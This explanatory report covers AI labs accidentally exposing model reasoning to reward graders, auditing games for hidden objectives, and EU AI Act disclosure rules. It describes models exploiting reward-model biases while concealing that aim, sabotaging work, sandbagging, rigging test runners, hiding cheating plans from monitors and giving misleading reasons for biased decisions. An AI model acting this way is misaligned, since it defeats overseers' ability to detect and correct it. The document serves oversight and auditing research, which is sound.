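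Both companies had stated that they kept reasoning out of the reward, but readers had no way to check either statement. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI has committed not to optimise reasoning directly, because even a reward for shorter or more readable reasoning could stop the text from reflecting how the model reached its answer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that no reward or penalty in the model's RL training had depended on the content of its reasoning.

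### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected customers. The update discloses that a technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

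*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to prevent this. Later system cards reported the same problem in three more models.

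| Model | Reasoning exposed to the reward | Where Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples | Opus 4.6 system card |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, later error | No figure | Risk update, April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Risk update, April 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes | Opus 4.7 system card |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% of episodes | Opus 4.8 system card, May 2026 |
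| Mythos 5 | "A small fraction of episodes" | Mythos 5 system card, June 2026 |

The original disclosure for Opus 4.6 was badly incomplete. Anthropic reported an error that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, but a second error that it had not yet noticed was probably exposing far more. Anthropic would very likely have published the same system card even if a law had required the full specification, because it could not disclose an error it did not know about.

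The entry for Mythos 5 is the least informative, although the public uses the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described the share only as small, so a reader cannot tell whether it was closer to 0.1% or 8%.

Anthropic describes the error in Mythos Preview without explaining how staff found it or when it began. The company removed some text from the public version of this description to protect intellectual property. Its technical employees can read the removed text, and the company planned to show it to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. The only public indication of how long the error lasted is the list of affected models, from which Redwood concluded that the error had gone unnoticed for a long time.

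Before using its training environments, Anthropic checked them for opportunities to hack the reward and for mismatches between the prompt's instructions and what the reward measured. The check caught numerous faults, but Anthropic has not measured how many it misses. A grader that scores the right task but also receives a few paragraphs of reasoning it was not meant to see has neither kind of fault, so it could easily pass.

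### Whether the exposure did harm

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible, including on the model's ability to keep information out of its reasoning. More generally, Anthropic judged that the mistakes it found while developing the model did not pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models. Redwood points out that protecting the model's reasoning had not been a top priority because Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading it.

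Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for damage. In one test, the model had to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a particular keyword. Opus 4.8 was among the worst of the Claude models tested, and a model that is bad at this is probably also bad at concealing things in its reasoning. Another test used mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known solutions. When Opus 4.8 answered correctly, its reasoning revealed the method about as often as that of other recent Claude models.

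A reader commenting on Redwood's post compared these results with those for Opus 4.7. Exposure had fallen from 7.8% of episodes to 0.1%, but the physics and mathematics results had not changed significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier models, but it provides little evidence about whether a model has become less likely to admit to cheating, because hiding a physics theorem would not benefit a model and graders have no reason to penalise it for mentioning one.

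Other readers disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning could have affected the reward. One argued that in office work or computer use, the grader only needs to check whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a model grader might well mark down an answer if the reasoning included a plan to cheat.

Either could be right, depending on the grader. A program that compares the final number with the correct one gives the same score whatever else is in its input. But Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are reward models and can respond to anything in the text. The published figure of 8% combines both kinds of grader. If Anthropic published the share for preference models alone, readers would have a much better idea of how many episodes could have taught the model to change its reasoning.

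### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

In its April post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. On 8 May, in a statement shared by its president, Brockman (2026), OpenAI announced that it had found limited accidental grading of reasoning that affected released models. Experienced outsiders had judged the training process by the models' behaviour and missed the error, though they may still have been right that the behaviour was largely undamaged.

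OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's reasoning, and found the problem by running the system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's report on the results. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (recorded attempts at a task).

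OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its report gives several kinds of evidence:

- The graders' scores did not differ measurably when they could see the reasoning.
- A score for how well the reasoning reveals the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training.
- OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on this score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
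- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning and looked for changes in it. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected released model.

OpenAI (2026) also announced better detection during training, safeguards against accidental grading, and internal checks meant to catch such errors before release. Detection during training would be the most important improvement because engineers could correct a grader before the model had learned much from it, whereas the scan of past runs found the errors only after training was over.

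### What an outside reviewer could judge

OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its report, so the review was also a small test of whether the draft told a specialist reader enough. The reviewer at first struggled to evaluate key claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. This result was better than the COMPare team got from most of its letters to medical journals, perhaps because OpenAI had asked for comments and could still change the text. Redwood does not list the additions, so other readers cannot tell what the report would have left out without the review.

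The published report left unclear whether the 1.5% referred to all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL training or only part of it. Its comparison of graders was also too coarse to rule out a small effect. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood's reviewer thought that a change of prompt alone could plausibly make graders disagree 3% of the time, in which case a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed.

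To show why 1% could matter, Redwood describes a hypothetical case. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions a harmful goal in its reasoning, and the grader lowers the score in those cases and no others. The share of all trajectories that teach the model to stop mentioning the goal is then

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as high.) OpenAI's general score for the reasoning might not change at all, because the model would have stopped mentioning only one rare subject.

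Whether 15 in a million is negligible depends on the size of the training run. Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, such trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens, assuming they were of average length. In a run a thousand times smaller, they would contain about 150,000. OpenAI keeps the real size secret for commercial reasons, and Redwood calls the size the most important fact missing from the report.

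OpenAI's separate experiments partly make up for this. The company said that nearly all of them exposed more samples than the real training had, which let readers compare the two without learning the size of either. Redwood found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might remove a rare admission of a harmful goal much sooner than it changes a model's general tone, and Redwood wanted experiments on properties like such admissions. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

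The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, estimating that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused, and that there was a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed signs of harmful goals. These are one person's estimates, and they depend on how much the reader trusts the company. If readers assume that the missing information would support OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable. If they disregard every claim that lacks published evidence, the case is somewhat weaker. Redwood considers the report "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect OpenAI of choosing evidence to reassure them.

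A regulator might reasonably start from the most suspicious of these positions, since a company that had damaged its model would have a motive to publish only the reassuring results. Redwood could not demand more, because it saw the draft at OpenAI's invitation. It also has some reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, since it hopes they will ask it for similar reviews. Even so, it published its doubts and identified the missing fact.

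### Reading what the grader receives

Redwood proposes two checks that could have exposed Anthropic's error sooner. The simpler one is for someone to read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. The samples have to come from the actual run, because a written description or diagram of the grader would repeat the same mistake about what the grader receives.

If a share $p$ of the samples contains reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 contains reasoning is $1-(1-p)^{100}$. The table applies this formula to the reported errors.

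| Share exposed | Reported case | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood acknowledges that the earlier Opus 4.6 error would have been harder to find this way. That error may also have mattered more than an error of its size usually would, because it was concentrated near the end of training. Redwood suggests focusing some checks on especially influential stages such as this final one.

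Reading a few grader inputs from each environment would also help, because it would find rare faults that 100 samples from the whole run would probably miss. The error in Mythos Preview affected three specific areas, and if a faulty environment passes the reasoning to the grader every time, one sample from that environment is enough to reveal the fault.

The person reading the samples also has to know that the grader's input should not contain reasoning, because otherwise it may look normal. Redwood suspects that many teams at Anthropic were building environments separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, although it calls this wild speculation. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken one person about two weeks.

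Random samples are less useful before the first large training run, because engineers may not yet have a representative set of environments. Engineers could still find an error after training one model and correct it before training the next. If staff had read 100 inputs from Opus 4.6's training, they might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview.

### Changing only the reasoning

In Redwood's other check, engineers change only the reasoning in a finished episode and recalculate the reward, without having to read the inputs. If the reward changes, the reasoning affects it.

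Language model graders may give the same episode slightly different scores each time, so engineers first have to measure this variation. If a grader scores an unchanged episode 7.1, 6.9 and 7.0 out of 10, then gives it 5.2, 5.0 and 5.1 after engineers replace the reasoning, the difference is far too large to be ordinary variation. A small effect takes many more trials to detect. If repeated scores typically vary by half a point, engineers would need nearly 20,000 pairs of scores to measure an average effect to within a hundredth of a point. A computer can run this many comparisons, and frontier training produces plenty of episodes to test.

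The replacement text also matters. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the grader reacts only when the reasoning mentions a harmful goal, so swapping one harmless chain of thought for another would leave the score unchanged and the grader would pass the test. To find the fault, engineers would have to insert the kind of statement they fear training might suppress, such as an admission of cheating.

The two checks can also give different results for the same grader. A program that receives the reasoning but uses only the final number would fail the first check and pass the second. The reasoning doesn't affect the reward yet, but it would if engineers replaced the program with a language model.

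Automated tests could catch some of these leaks before training starts. One commenter on Redwood's post called this a solved problem in software development, where engineers routinely run such tests before deploying new code. For example, a test could place a unique string in the reasoning and stop the run if the string reached a grader. This would check every environment included in the test, even those that random sampling would probably miss. It would miss leaks in environments that engineers added without the test, or where code summarised the reasoning and dropped the string before passing it on.

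Even a perfect record of what graders received would not show whether a model's reasoning is reliable. Redwood thinks other influences may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. For example, rewarding a certain style in a model's answers can change the style of its reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning.

Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins that the "Nerdy" reward had encouraged. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models in this chain did have incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A full account of what shaped Mythos Preview's reasoning would therefore need to include those models' specifications too.

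## Finding a hidden objective with and without the training data

Nobody knows how many flawed objectives AI companies have failed to notice, so real incidents cannot show how often an inspection would find one. Researchers can measure this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a game with four teams. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether investigators can find a misaligned objective.

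### A model trained to exploit its reward

Marks and colleagues gave their model the aim of exploiting systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF, and of keeping this aim secret. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training, which they repeated with some changes on another model:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for film recommendations or for numbers with needless decimal places.
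2. The researchers trained it on answers that exploited the biases, then used RL to strengthen the habit and teach the model to hide its aim.
3. They trained it to resist questions designed to make it confess.

One of the reward model's supposed biases was to give an extremely low score to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping quiet about such effects was another way to score well.

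The researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage. In the replica, the model still came to exploit these five more often, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. A list of everything the second stage rewarded would have left out part of what the model did. The first-stage documents would have revealed much more because they also described the omitted biases.

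*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Auditors also vary in skill, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer, so nobody can tell how much a team's result depended on its information and how much on its ability. The result shows that people can find a planted objective, but it is weak evidence about natural flaws, which may have no document describing them, and about ordinary releases, where reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

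### Replacing the teams with AI agents

AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a network. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

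The interpretability tools and a search engine that finds passages in the training data by meaning were key to winning. An auditor who notices that a model keeps recommending films can search the data and find a document that explains why. This is the most direct evidence that access to training data helps to expose a hidden objective. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

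Auditors without the training data can try to make the model reproduce it. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of the results revealed something about the biases. When the model continued a passage that described an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the results did. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one clue. Neither method worked on the replica, which had learned to conceal its aim more thoroughly.

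Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of components. One component became active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a decimal place. The same component responded to the training documents about the biases. An auditor with access to both the model's internals and the documents could have used this link to connect habits that otherwise seem unrelated, but the researchers did not test whether an auditor would do so.

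### Audits with different kinds of access

AuditBench covers a wider range of flaws, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or writing programs that merely pass the tests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the benchmark cannot measure the value of disclosing it. But the most successful tools sometimes recovered something similar to that data. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent used a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It found the bias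 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, but rarely found it with ordinary chat.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. An automated agent tested these models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

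| Game | What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, one agent | Chat, training data, internal activity | Found in 13% of runs |
| Hidden objective, pooled agents | Chat, training data, internal activity | Found in 42% of runs |
| AuditBench, all models | Chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench, all models | Chat, plus text continuations prompted by a helper model | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, easiest models | Chat and internal activity | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
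| AuditBench, hardest models | Chat and internal activity | 3.8 percentage points below chat alone |
| Saboteurs, automated report | Test conversations | 1 of 3 identified |
| Saboteurs, human auditor | The automated report and the test conversations | 3 of 3 identified, no false alarms |

The games had different models and rules, so a higher figure in one does not mean its auditors had better tools. Comparisons within a game are more informative. In AuditBench, access to internal activity helped the agent with some models and distracted it from better approaches with others. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations, not from documents describing it, and had received the stronger training against confession.

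Even good evidence often went unused. In one case, a tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong hint that the model hardcoded answers to tests, but the agents kept asking the model generic questions about coding. In the sabotage game, the automated auditor usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but lost them when it summarised thousands at once. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Publishing many training records could cause the same problem if nobody had time to read the important parts.

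Games about deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, have been harder for auditors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no reliable general way to detect sandbagging. Further training on the task could eliminate it but was less useful for detecting it, and outside testers do not always have the access needed to train a model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that talking with the models was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

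Training data is also useful for auditing *fine-tuning* services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents read a customer's dataset and used it to decide how to test the resulting model. They could detect some covert attacks, including harmful requests written in a cipher. A tester without the data would have to guess that a cipher was involved.

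### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its specification contains no error, so a reader may find nothing wrong with the specification. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

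The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same 10 points, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasises this combination of competence and an unwanted goal.

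A full specification of CoinRun would include the positions of the coins, so a careful reader could notice the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But to notice such an ambiguity, a reader has to think of the alternative goal, and a realistic environment has many more possible alternatives. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach yellow lines in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem. The designers might have meant either the colour or the shape, and a reader could not tell from the reward which the agent would learn.

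Researchers have since developed training methods that look for such ambiguities automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method that favours training situations with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that always runs right has no regret on a level with the coin at the end, but up to 10 points of regret when the coin is elsewhere. The method would therefore choose more levels with the coin elsewhere, which teach the agent to seek it. This helps only if the designers can generate those levels and the reward is correct in them.

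The same problem occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all accurate, but a model could earn them by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on questions with the correct answer in random positions.

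Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about what guessing would achieve. When trained instead on the same questions with shuffled answers, it scored about 67%. Some models worked out the correct number in their reasoning and then selected A anyway. But larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, even though they had the same training questions and reward.

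Anyone who looked at a few dozen of the training questions would have noticed that the answer was always A. The written reward gave points for a correct answer in the right format, so reading it would not have revealed this pattern. Even a reader with the questions could not have known which models would learn the shortcut or how far it would spread. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose a harmful option in 84% of samples when it was labelled A and in none when it was labelled B. The researchers used only one such prompt, but swapping the labels rules out a simple preference for the harmful option. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled questions fixed some models, but others continued to favour A.

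### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

A reader who finds a flaw in a reward may still not know how serious its effects will be. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and engaging in sabotage. The researchers had told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them in environments that Anthropic had used for its real products.

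Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training through RLHF, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting changes neither the reward nor the ways to exploit it. The wording of the training prompts can therefore affect what a model learns from the same flaw, so a complete specification should include those prompts.

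Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave a model 4 points for passing a programming problem's tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the required format. The tests had three known weaknesses, including one that let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to anything it was compared with.

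Models readily learned to cheat, even when the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to exploit them. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst case, a model framed a colleague in 71% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 14.8%. In some settings, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before any RL, an effect Anthropic had not found.

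Yudelson and Ivanov did not teach their two models about cheating in advance, and used a more varied set of programming tasks. One model often wrote "let's cheat" and learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour. The researchers tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models during training that cheating was terrible, which had almost no effect. Possible explanations include the lack of synthetic documents, the choice of models and too little training. A reader who finds a weakness in a published grader can therefore predict that a model may exploit it, but has little basis for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

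Published rules for good behaviour do not solve this problem either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same RL. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared.

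The constitution changed the model's explanations. The model produced an argument that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a prison knife was "just a small weapon". In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating when models had been trained on a constitution. A reader who had only the constitution would have expected better behaviour than the later reward produced.

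### How a KL penalty affects reasoning

Golechha and colleagues also noticed an effect that Anthropic had not described. Their Olmo 32B model learned to cheat both with and without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its reference model. Without the penalty, it tended to discuss the cheating openly in its reasoning, but with the penalty it more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a program that cheated.

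A likely explanation is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the program. The reference model rarely writes about rigging tests, so reasoning that openly plans to rig them increases the penalty. Suppose two versions of a cheating answer both earn the full 5 points before the penalty, but the log-probability ratio in the penalty is 100 for open reasoning and 20 for reasoning that looks honest. With the β of 0.02 used in the experiment, the open version scores 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 and the misleading one scores 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.6.

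The difference persisted when the team repeated the runs. Applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the rate of misleading reasoning, so the explanation is probably incomplete. The models that reasoned openly also misbehaved more in other tests, so removing the penalty could make cheating easier to detect but worsen its wider effects.

In the runs that showed this effect, no grader scored the content of the reasoning. A company could therefore keep its graders from reading a model's reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI intended to do, and still give the model an incentive to conceal its plans. To check for this, a reader would need to know how strong the penalty is and whether it applies to the reasoning.

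### Asking the model what it learned

If the training records are secret, an auditor might ask the model to explain its decisions. *Do models say what they learn?* reports a preliminary experiment on a small language model that assessed loan applications. The researchers labelled every Canadian applicant "approve" and every American applicant "reject", then rewarded the model for matching the labels. On 2,000 new applications, it followed this rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason.

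Each of the model's explanations sounded reasonable on its own. Two applicants were identical except for nationality, and each spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model described the shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. When the researchers changed the nationality in the application but kept the model's reasoning fixed, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the bias mostly affected the model's reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

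A chat model may avoid citing nationality because its earlier training discouraged this, and other models may cite it more often. But the model also rarely cited most of the other characteristics the researchers tested, including some that a lender might legitimately consider. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that such omissions make auditing harder. Its researchers planted race, gender and age biases in models for clinical use, and an auditing agent that could use only the models' text was much more successful with those that stated their bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). Three tools for examining the models' internal activity did not reliably make up for this. All three helped find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

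The loan model's written reward function would have looked harmless, since it gave up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 1 for the right format. Anyone with the labelled applications could have sorted them by nationality and seen the rule at once. An auditor with access only to the model could also have found it by changing one detail of an application at a time, but only if they thought to change the nationality.

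## What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that sell such software in the EU will eventually have to document how they trained the model and what they are optimising. American rules on advanced AI concentrate on how companies assess and manage severe risks.

### The question in the EU AI Act

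The Act calls a company that develops an AI system, or sells it under its own name, a provider. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation on a list of subjects, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" (European Commission, *Annex IV*). Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a separate list, which includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*).

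| Part of the specification | High-risk systems (Annex IV) | General-purpose models (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What the system optimises for | What the model optimises for, "as applicable" |
| Discount factor, termination conditions, time step | Not named | Not named |
| Graders and what they read | Not named | Not named |
| Training data | Origin, selection and labelling, where relevant | Type, origin and curation |
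| True performance measure | Intended purpose, and why the performance metrics are appropriate | Intended tasks |
| Changes to the objective | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | No separate item, but providers must keep the documentation up to date |

Neither annex specifies how precise the answer must be. For the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI could have written that it optimised for correct, helpful and safe answers that users like. That would have hinted at the risk of flattery without showing whether the model would flatter users at the expense of the other aims. Both annexes also require "the relevance of the different parameters", which might mean the weights on the reward signals, but could equally mean the system's inputs or the numbers inside the network.

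The loan model's provider could truthfully state that it optimised the model for agreement with the labelled decisions. The disclosures that Annex IV requires about labelling procedures and discriminatory effects would be more likely to expose the bias.

Makers of self-driving cars will not have to comply with Annex IV directly. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the Act leaves vehicles and several other products to their own safety laws, which should eventually adopt corresponding requirements.

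### Who can read the answer

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers of high-risk systems to complete the documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. But of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, education and credit, only biometrics can currently require assessment by a notified body. The loan model's provider would therefore assess its own compliance, and perhaps no official would ever read the documentation.

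The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to hand over the documentation only if a national authority or the AI Office requests it. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Most free and open-source models are exempt, except those with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to have a significant impact across the EU.

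Companies that build products on someone else's model receive the information listed in *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which has no item on what the model optimises for. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. A database will also cover high-risk systems, and most of it will be public under *Article 71* (European Commission). Its entries will include the system's intended purpose and a basic description of the information it uses, but not the reward (*Annex II*, Statewatch).

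*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials who read the full documentation to protect trade secrets, so they could not normally ask outside researchers for a second opinion.

Under *Article 74*, an authority that doubts the documentation of a high-risk system may ask for the source code if two conditions are met: the code must be necessary for judging whether the system complies, and checks based on the provider's own documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These conditions protect companies from speculative searches, but they also make it less likely that anyone will find an error that isn't apparent from the documents, such as a grader that reads the wrong text. The article also doesn't make clear whether "source code" includes programs used only in training, which would contain the reward.

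The July amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises, question staff, appoint independent experts, and order companies to explain these systems and give access to them. These powers could plausibly extend to running a reward model on chosen answers. But the office can use them only to enforce duties in the Act, which do not include having a well-designed reward.

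### What applies in December 2026

The documentation duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Smaller companies will be able to fill in a simplified form. The amendment that postponed the duties did not change the wording on optimisation in either annex.

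The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). Model providers have been subject to fines since 2 August 2026 (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It applies to breaches of the Act and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests. For high-risk systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists the same maximum for breaching a provider's main duties, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information. Smaller companies face lower limits.

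These fines could make a company much more careful than a conference checklist does. But the Commission can fine a model provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a company documents that its graders never see the model's reasoning, but an unnoticed software error shows it to them. The Commission would first have to discover the error, then decide whether failing to check the graders' inputs was negligent.

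### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a clearer idea of what counts as an adequate answer. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must do so in another adequate way. The July 2026 amendment describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

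Two chapters of the Code are relevant to objectives. The European Commission (2025) links the transparency chapter, which comes with a Model Documentation Form, to the basic documentation duties for all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a model report.

| Document | Field | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation form | Design of the training process | Training stages, main techniques and what the model is designed to optimise for |
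| Documentation form | Decision rationale | Why the developer made its key training choices |
| Documentation form | Intended uses and acceptable use policy | What the developer wants people to do with the model |
| Documentation form | Training data | Whether training used, for example, users' data or synthetic data |
| Model report | Model description | Training method and data in outline, and how the model tends to behave |
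| Model report | Intended behaviour | Principles, how the model should rank them, topics it should refuse, and the system prompt |
| Model report | Risk assessment | Evaluation results, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs |

The form's sample answer about the training process describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences, to align it with human values and make it more useful. OpenAI could have given much the same answer before and after the GPT-4o update. An official would learn that the developer used preference data, but not what instructions the raters received, which other signals entered the reward or how much each counted.

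Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years. The AI Office could request them to trace changes in the stated objective, but outsiders can't see them because they stay with the company.

Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office a model report, without being asked, by the time they release the model. They can take up to 15 more working days if they send an interim report and the office accepts that they are acting in good faith. The report's section on intended behaviour covers roughly what OpenAI publishes in its Model Spec. It could have exposed a rule like Meta's rule allowing romantic conversations with children, if Meta had treated its content standards as part of the model's intended behaviour. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

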